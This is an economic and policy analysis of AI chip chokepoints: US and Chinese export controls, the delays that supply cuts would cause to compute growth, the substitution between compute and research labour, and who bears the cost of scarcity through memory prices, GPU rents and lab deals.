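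Supporters say the controls buy time, opponents say they speed up China's efforts to replace American technology, and both can be true. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot by themselves secure a lasting American lead. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes Huawei as the main beneficiary, because the controls protected it from foreign competition and Chinese customers gave it their orders. Some analysts expect Chinese accelerators to supply 90 per cent of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

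Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use, in a loose scenario and a strict one. In the loose scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the strict one, the United States blocks rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
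|---|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in every column, as long as they don't affect how quickly Chinese production grows. If they turned slow growth into fast growth, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030, the same as with loose controls and slow growth. The opponents' argument therefore holds only if strict controls greatly speed up Chinese production, and even then the controls would have given the United States a bigger lead in the meantime.

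The evidence that export controls have spurred China's chip industry is mixed. Huawei executives have acknowledged that American policy helped transform the company. But China was already subsidising its chip and AI industries before 2022, and when the United States offered the H200, Chinese officials refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for domestic chips. China's refusal weakens Huang's argument that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology, because China can limit that dependence by restricting imports, as it did in 2026.

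A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on EUV machines and HBM limits how many chips it can make for them. The case against controls is strongest for the first kind of ban, particularly on chips that Huawei can nearly match, and weaker for the second, because Chinese toolmakers need many years to replace ASML and its suppliers. Rostoum argues that governments have to keep updating controls faster than companies can find ways around them.

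The value of a temporary lead depends on what AI can do by the time the lead ends. Rhodium Group traces much of the disagreement to this question. If AI systems will soon build their successors without human help, a lead of a few years could be decisive, and a later Chinese recovery would matter less. If progress is more gradual, China has time to catch up, and American companies that lost the Chinese market may not regain it.

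### China's draft controls on AI

China may soon impose similar controls on its own AI companies. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites and apps. US chip controls had an equally large gap until November, when the United States began requiring licenses for remote use.

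If officials refused them licences, Chinese companies would bear the cost, as Nvidia has. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, so companies that publish their models would lose less. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which already shows officials who is selling what abroad.

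## How much would a restriction slow AI?

A single lasting cut of 30 per cent in the supply of new AI chips would delay the growth of computing power by less than five months. A cut that lowered the growth rate year after year would cause a much longer delay. The effect of either on AI progress depends on whether developers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms, and the evidence on that is mixed.

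### How long a cut delays supply

A restriction slows the flow of new chips but leaves existing ones running. In January 2026, the world's existing AI chips had more computing power than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The flow of new chips is large by comparison. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom alone shipped Google TPU accelerators equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about an eighth of the January total.

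In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Suppose a chokepoint holder cuts new chips by 30 per cent for good, and growth otherwise continues as before. The delay is the time that supply needs to grow back what it lost:

delay = ln(1 / 0.7) / ln(2.5) = 0.39 years

That is 4.7 months, and it is the same for every later level of supply.

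If holders slowed their expansion so that sales of computing power grew 1.75-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, each year would bring a further 30 per cent cut and add another 4.7 months of delay. The table shows the position after three years, with today's level set at 100. It assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold a year until now and that no chips go out of use.

| After three years | No cut | Lasting 30% cut | Growth of 1.75-fold a year |
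|---|---|---|---|
| New computing power sold per quarter | 1,563 | 1,094 | 536 |
| Months behind | 0 | 4.7 | 14 |
| Computing power in use | 1,563 | 1,124 | 814 |
| Months behind | 0 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

The stock of working chips falls behind by less than sales do, because it includes everything sold before the cut. But this softens the effect only modestly, because when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60 per cent of the computing power in use is less than a year old.

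The same cut causes a longer delay when supply is growing slowly. If supply grows 1.5-fold a year, a 30 per cent cut would delay AI by nearly 11 months. Growth may well slow even without a restriction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to build times. On recent trends OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would postpone that to about 2035. A restriction in the 2030s could therefore delay AI more than one of the same size today.

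### From cut to effect

AI developers would not notice most cuts immediately. The chip times below are rough sums of typical production steps, and any stocks held along the way would lengthen them.

| Input | Time until fewer chips are running | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | About a year for the first effect, several years for the full one | Chipmakers need perhaps six months to install and test a machine, and its first wafers need about six more to become working servers |
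| Leading-edge wafers | About six months, or two to three years if the holder delays a new fab instead | A wafer spends three to four months in the fab, and packaging and server assembly take two or three more |
| HBM | About three months if the maker ships fewer finished stacks, about eight if it starts fewer wafers | Only packaging and server assembly follow delivery, but making and stacking the memory takes about five months |
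| Gallium | More than 11 months for a ban on one country | China's ban on sales to the United States lasted that long without any known stoppage at a chipmaker |
| Electricity | Immediate if a running data centre loses power, often years if a new one is refused a connection | Chips need power all the time, while a refusal matters only from the day the site would have opened |

Electricity is the only input here that can affect chips already installed as well as the supply of new ones, because chips can't run without power. No single electricity supplier could restrict power to AI as a whole.

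A cut in EUV machine deliveries has the weakest effect at first, because each year's deliveries add to several hundred machines already in use. If ASML delivered 30 per cent fewer machines than planned from 2027 on, chipmakers would have 6 per cent fewer machines at the end of 2027, and 14 per cent fewer at the end of 2029, than they would have had without the cut. This assumes that ASML's planned output stays at 110 machines a year after 2028.

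How much a cut in an input would reduce AI chip output depends on how much of that input goes into AI chips. Almost all HBM does, so a cut in HBM would reduce AI chip output almost in proportion. But the four big American chip designers take only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers. If wafer output fell by 30 per cent, they could still get as many wafers as before by raising their share to about 17 per cent, which would leave fewer for phones and computers.

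### Compute and algorithms

A better algorithm for training or running a model gets the same result from fewer operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the largest may have taken more (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

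A restriction on chips could hardly prevent a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would finish one in under five hours. According to the Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it to test ideas, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. The rest went on experiments and on training that did not directly produce a released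 model. A shortage of chips would therefore slow AI mainly by reducing the number of experiments developers can run to find better algorithms.

### Can ideas replace chips?

Compute and research labour are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. If every idea needs a test run of fixed size, they are complements, and a lab that loses 30 per cent of its compute can test only 70 per cent as many ideas, however many researchers it hires. If researchers can design cleverer, smaller experiments, they are substitutes, and hiring more researchers can make up for some of the lost compute.

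Economists often describe such cases with the formula

output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. A σ above 1 makes the inputs substitutes, and a σ near 0 makes them complements.

| Compute | Research labour | Output if σ = 2.58 | Output if σ is close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 100 | 84 | 70 |
| 70 | 134 | 100 | 70 |
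| 70 | 200 | 129 | 70 |

The estimate of 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they found that the companies used much more compute per employee when compute became cheap relative to wages, which suggests that compute and labor are good substitutes. But frontier models also grew over those years, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

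The study cannot establish which version is right. It has only 27 observations, and it assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Getting the size of that fraction wrong would matter little, but if the fraction changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

Other evidence leans towards compute and research being complements. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. (Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. They argue that model research mattered more than the second figure suggests, because much of it went into making very large training runs possible. Such improvements are of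 little use to a lab without the chips for a large run. Their test runs were about ten million times smaller than 10²⁶ operations, so they could not directly measure how much model research contributed to large runs.

Davidson (2026) makes a similar point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, using a hypothetical design that saves 10 per cent of the compute in a small run and 75 per cent in a large one. Davidson doubts that such scale-dependence would do much to stop AI from improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

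Whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements matters less once AI systems do the research, because they run on chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If both compute for experiments and AI labour fell by 30 per cent, output in the formula would fall by 30 per cent whatever σ is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated researchers competing for a fixed stock of chips, but it leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it cannot show how tightly chip supply would limit research.

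### From chips to capabilities

It is possible to put rough limits on the delay. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. At the lowest estimate, if algorithms improved threefold a year however few chips there were, computing power multiplied by efficiency would grow 7.5-fold a year. A lasting 30 per cent cut in computing power would then delay progress by only about two months.

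At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. In this model, a cut in compute also slows algorithms, so capabilities eventually fall as far behind as compute does.

| Delay in AI capabilities | Algorithms improve regardless of compute | Algorithms depend entirely on compute |
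|---|---|---|
| Lasting 30% cut | 2 months | 5 months |
| Growth of 1.75-fold a year, after three years | 6 months | 14 months |

The table assumes that developers' compute falls as far behind as chip sales do, so it somewhat overstates the delay. Leading labs could also outbid other users for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that they use a minority of the world's supply. A lab could offset a 30 per cent cut in that supply by raising its share by 43 per cent. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

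Whitfill and colleagues measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, slowing the growth of compute from 2.5-fold to 1.75-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time to about 11.5 months. They tested part of the model on two families of open models, each with several sizes trained by the same methods, and found that time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. This supports the link from compute to capability but doesn't test their assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute alone, which produces the larger delays.

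Any of these delays would shrink if AI began to speed up its own improvement without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual increase in productivity is 9 per cent per point, but that it is rising.

### Responses to scarcity

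When chips are scarce, developers have a reason to use fewer of them. To make up for a 30 per cent cut, a lab would need to be 43 per cent more efficient than it would otherwise have been, which is about four months of progress if efficiency triples each year. Chip designers already economise on scarce parts, for instance by putting fewer layers of memory on each accelerator.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a lab with little compute to become more efficient: inventing better methods, copying those of leading labs, and training on the output of rivals' models. Only inventing better methods could take such a lab past the leaders. Chinese labs have relied partly on the other two. But if a restriction hit every leading lab at once, they would have no one ahead of them to copy, and all of them would have to invent better methods themselves.

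High prices also help pay for new capacity. The chokepoint holders have plenty of cash, so the money matters more when it comes from buyers willing to take on the risk of building, or goes to new suppliers. Lenders recently committed $34.5 billion to finance more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*. Since a fab takes two to three years to build, higher prices would do little to ease a restriction in its first two years but could offset much of it later.

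### If demand weakens

All the delays above assume that buyers want every chip on sale. The 2.5-fold growth rate measures sales, which in a slump would depend on what customers could afford instead of what fabs could make. If customers wanted only 70 per cent of the chips suppliers could make, cutting output to 30 per cent below capacity would keep prices up but would not delay AI.

Companies could reach the limit of what they can spend on compute while they still want more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to spend more. If they had a fixed budget for chips, a 30 per cent cut in supply would raise the price by 43 per cent and leave sellers with the same revenue. Developers would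 still get fewer chips, but the higher price would not bring in extra money to build new fabs.

The Anthropic financing also depends on expected demand, because it relies on the company's promise to lease the systems for five years. If lenders stopped believing such promises, the growth of computing power could slow more than it would under any of the cuts in this section, even if no holder restricted supply.

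## Who goes without when supply is short?

When chip supply falls 30 per cent short of demand, some buyers still get all they wanted and others get nothing. A supplier can sell to the highest bidders, which leaves out buyers with little money, or it can keep its price down and choose whom to serve, which leaves out buyers with no contract. In 2026 many small AI companies and makers of cheap electronics lacked both money and contracts.

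### Bidding and allocation

Suppose a supplier has 70 chips at a list price of $30, and three buyers want 100 between them.

| Buyer | Chips wanted | Worth of each to the buyer | Chips received by bidding | Chips received if contract holders come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, most urgent uses | 40 | $100 | 40 | 40 |
| Cloud company, other uses | 20 | $40 | 10 | 20 |
| Start-up | 20 | $80 | 20 | 5 |
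| University | 20 | $35 | 0 | 5 |

If buyers bid for the chips, the price settles at $40 and the university gets nothing. If the supplier keeps its list price, fills the cloud company's contract in full and splits the rest evenly, the university gets 5 chips. But the start-up then gets 5 instead of 20, while the cloud company gets 20 chips that it values half as much as the start-up does.

The supplier earns $2,800 from bidding but only $2,100 from allocation. Under allocation, the cloud company keeps most of the $700 difference, and it can earn more by reselling 15 chips to the start-up for between $40 and $80 each. The start-up then has its 20 chips, but the cloud company collects much of the scarcity rent.

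TSMC mostly allocates its wafers in advance, while memory makers sign long contracts with their largest customers and sell to the rest at market prices.

### Memory for phones, computers and cars

The large cloud companies get memory first. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* finds that high prices do not stop them from buying, and that their multi-year contracts protect them from later shortages. Makers of consumer electronics pay more for what is left. Going into 2026, Dell expected to raise its PC prices by 15 to 20 per cent. Lenovo also planned increases, and in June Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, blamed memory costs for higher prices on new products.

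CSIS puts DRAM at up to 30 per cent of the input costs of phones and laptops. If the price of memory doubled again, a device at the top of that range would cost 30 per cent more to make. Memory is an even larger part of the component cost of an AI chip, but the chip's designer can absorb the increase because its margins are so high. At a gross margin of 71 per cent, Nvidia spends $29 producing every $100 of sales. If 63 per cent of that went on memory, doubling the memory price would still leave Nvidia a gross profit of $53. A laptop that sells for $1,000 and costs $800 to build, including $240 of memory, would lose $40 after the same increase. Its maker would have to raise the price, fit less memory or stop selling it.

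Cheap devices are affected most because their buyers are the least willing to pay more. CSIS expects the shortage to hit entry-level computers hard, although the retailer Best Buy reported that customers were still buying laptops at higher prices. Samsung has an advantage over other phone makers because it produces its own memory. Carmakers cannot easily switch suppliers because they need a long time to test and approve each part, but some of their suppliers have signed long-term contracts with Micron.

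Nine American trade associations have asked the US government to ensure that existing memory capacity reaches consumer-facing companies. The government, rather than the memory makers, would then decide who gets supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron oppose this, arguing that intervention could make the shortage worse. Apple has asked for permission to use Chinese memory in less sensitive devices. The two main Chinese makers, CXMT and YMTC, are on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military, so the government would have to decide whether cheaper phones are worth the security risk.

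### What it costs to rent an accelerator

Most AI developers rent at least some of their accelerators by the hour. Rents for older chips normally fall when better ones come out, but rents for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, rose through most of 2026.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Hourly, on the trading platform Ornn |
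| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly, on Ornn |
| Early November 2026 | $3.92 | Median advertised price, no commitment |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the Ornn prices from Jeong's report in inews24 (2026), and the advertised price from Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. These are different kinds of price, so the table overstates the rise between its first and last rows. Within each series, contract rents rose 38 per cent in five months and Ornn's rents rose 22 per cent in one. Jeong attributes the rise in Ornn's rents to companies that could not get newer chips and used the H100 instead.

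A university group with a $500,000 grant could have rented 33 H100s for a year at the October 2025 contract price, but only 24 at the March price, if it could find them. In March, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 older Nvidia chips had none to offer, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Large AI labs were holding much of that capacity. They sign four- or five-year contracts, often for 24,000 to 48,000 accelerators, while smaller labs and start-ups usually rent for one to three years. In 2026 the large labs also renewed their leases on older chips, keeping those chips off the market. Some smaller companies responded by offering longer commitments and paying more than 20 per cent in advance. SiliconANGLE (2026), using data from the start-up Silicon Data, reports that others paid above the current rate to lock in future access.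 Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them, as the cloud company does in the example.

Small renters also paid more per chip. SpaceX, which rents out data centres, charged about $15 an hour per chip for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and $10 to $12 for large ones. It cut the small-cluster price to the large-cluster level in late November, according to Parekh.

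That cut was part of a wider fall. By the end of November, Ornn's rent for the B300 was down 24 per cent from mid-October. The new American rule on remote access may push chips that Chinese companies had been renting in Southeast Asia back onto the market. JPMorgan also forecasts that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some start-ups are now trying to rent out servers they no longer need. A company that signed a three-year lease in the autumn to escape the shortage could pay more than competitors that waited.

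Musk claims that rents are falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out both. If he is right, supply is easing first for small renters, while developers who need one very large cluster for training still face a shortage.

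### Deals between rivals

A lab that runs out of compute has to limit how much its customers can use. Anthropic rationed access to its Claude models in early 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. It then rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, from SpaceX, whose own AI model, Grok, competes with Claude. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had earlier called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". Anthropic used the new capacity to double the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and to stop reducing them at peak times.

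SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres (Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), so the chips were worth more to its competitor, Anthropic. At a rent of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year for about 300 megawatts. Patel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion, which implies that building 300 megawatts would also cost about $15 billion. Anthropic would therefore pay roughly the full construction cost every year to have the capacity immediately.

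Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity, while Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Anthropic's payment would be close to what it spent each month on all its compute in the third quarter. The deal also leaves Anthropic dependent on a competitor, since the contract allows cancellation at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic's executives have told analysts that the deal will not continue past the middle of 2027, which Musk disputes.

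Smaller companies could not make such a deal. SemiAnalysis found that some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects in early 2026 because rising memory prices had made servers too expensive for the projects to be profitable.

### Do the largest labs gain?

Scarcity helps the largest labs keep competitors away from compute, but it has not let them charge their customers more. Parekh reports that since late August, rents for Nvidia's B200 have risen 48 per cent while the price of Anthropic's tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model, has fallen 49 per cent. A lab renting at market prices would need to get 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same ratio of revenue to rent.

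*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. It also quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who finds that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest. Many of them can do the work with a cheaper model.

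Start-ups that use open-weight models avoid the cost of training their own, which is the part of AI development that needs the largest clusters. But running these models still takes chips, and SemiAnalysis lists their popularity among the causes of the rental shortage. Open-weight models give more people access to AI without making compute less scarce, so they benefit chip owners as well as users.

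A price war while rents are rising also favours companies that can afford losses. Small labs that train their own models are in the worst position, because they pay more for chips and have to match falling prices. Scarcity therefore probably strengthens the largest labs against other labs, while open models limit what even the largest can earn.

### Where the profits go

Suppliers of scarce parts have earned much more than AI developers. The table uses results for July to September 2026, except for ASML's profit, which is an estimate based on its 2025 operating margin and is probably too low.

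| Company | Country | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per resident of the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | South Korea | $78 billion | $62 billion | $1,200 |
| TSMC | Taiwan | $46.7 billion | $27 billion | $1,200 |
| ASML | Netherlands | €11.7 billion | €4 billion | €230 |

ASML has the strongest monopoly but earned the least, though it has only begun to use the shortage to raise prices. SK Hynix's quarterly profit grew by about 72 trillion won ($54 billion) in a year. Most of its extra revenue came from higher prices, so the increase is a rough measure of its scarcity rent for the quarter. TSMC's moderate prices leave more of the rent with its customers, particularly Nvidia.

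South Korea earns most of this money abroad, so it adds to the country's exports as well as its corporate profits. Taxed at 25 per cent, about South Korea's top corporate rate, SK Hynix's profit for the quarter would bring the government roughly 21 trillion won ($16 billion) before any tax relief for new plants. Foreign shareholders receive much of the rest. The United States also collects scarcity rents through Nvidia and Micron, whose gross profit in its latest quarter was about $47 billion.

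### Countries without chips

Epoch AI's 2025 survey put the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for countries with almost 80 per cent of the world's people. The survey covered only a fraction of existing machines. It also recorded where machines were located rather than who used them, so chips in Virginia rented by a Brazilian company would count towards the US share.

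Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning computing and models that no other country can switch off. Gretzinger argues in *The Compute Bloc* that for most of them this can only mean running models on imported chips, because a leading-edge fab takes a decade to build and still needs ASML's machines.

Imported chips still give a country more independence than a subscription to a foreign model. The owner of a model can end a subscription overnight, but nobody can easily recall chips from a data centre in another country. If a country stopped receiving new chips and a fifth of its remaining stock went out of use each year, it would still have about half its compute after three years, and could use it to run open-weight models. But it would fall behind as other countries bought better chips.

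A state that holds one chokepoint could try to trade it for access to the others. The United Arab Emirates did this with energy and money, and obtained American licences for up to 35,000 accelerators. South Korea and Taiwan have more to offer, since no one can build an accelerator without them. But both depend on American technology, and the Dutch case suggests that such dependence weakens any threat to withhold supply.

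Gretzinger proposes that countries with no chokepoint use the size of their market as a bargaining tool instead. Companies that spend heavily on compute need customers, so the European Union could make access to its consumers conditional on a guaranteed supply. This gives little leverage during a shortage. China has one of the largest markets in the world, yet the United States has refused to sell it the best chips, and Nvidia expects to replace the lost sales with orders from other customers. Market size would give more leverage in a glut, when chip suppliers have spare output, but chips would then be easy to buy anyway.

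### Is it fair?

Controls on chips, models and cloud services also affect countries that have no part in the rivalry between the United States and China. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* gives three reasons to think this unjust:

- **Fair trade.** The philosopher Aaron James holds that trade should offer fair gains to everyone taking part. Controls tilt the rules against developing countries that already have few advantages in the digital economy.
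- **Coercion.** Laura Valentini argues that economic rules which restrict people's freedom must be justifiable to those people. Poor countries have no say over American licences.
- **Interdependence.** Charles Beitz argues that countries whose economies depend on one another owe each other a fair share of essential resources. AI infrastructure is becoming as essential as energy or water.

America's November 2026 rule illustrates the first argument. A Malaysian company needs a licence to import advanced chips into Malaysia, while an American company building next door is exempt. The coercion argument applies to restrictions but hardly to shortages, since nobody forbids a Kenyan university to rent chips it cannot afford. The interdependence argument covers both, but it faces the objection that chips, unlike rivers or oil fields, are made by people, and companies that had to share them might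 make fewer. Governments could avoid this by paying for shared computing centres, and *Silicon Borders* recommends that countries in the Middle East and North Africa pool their money to do so.

Defenders of the controls reply that advanced AI can help with weapons and cyberattacks, and that an American lead gives developers more time to make AI safe. If they are right, people in poor countries benefit too. *Silicon Borders* argues that the controls may not work and that governments can abuse them for economic gain.

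The security case for restricting chip sales is strongest when the buyer is a military rival. For sales to Malaysia or Brazil, the security concern is that chips could be passed on to that rival. Checking who uses the chips would prevent that with less burden on local companies than requiring a licence for every import. Exempting American companies from controls is harder to defend on security grounds, because a Chinese customer can rent chips from an American-owned data centre as well as from a Malaysian one.
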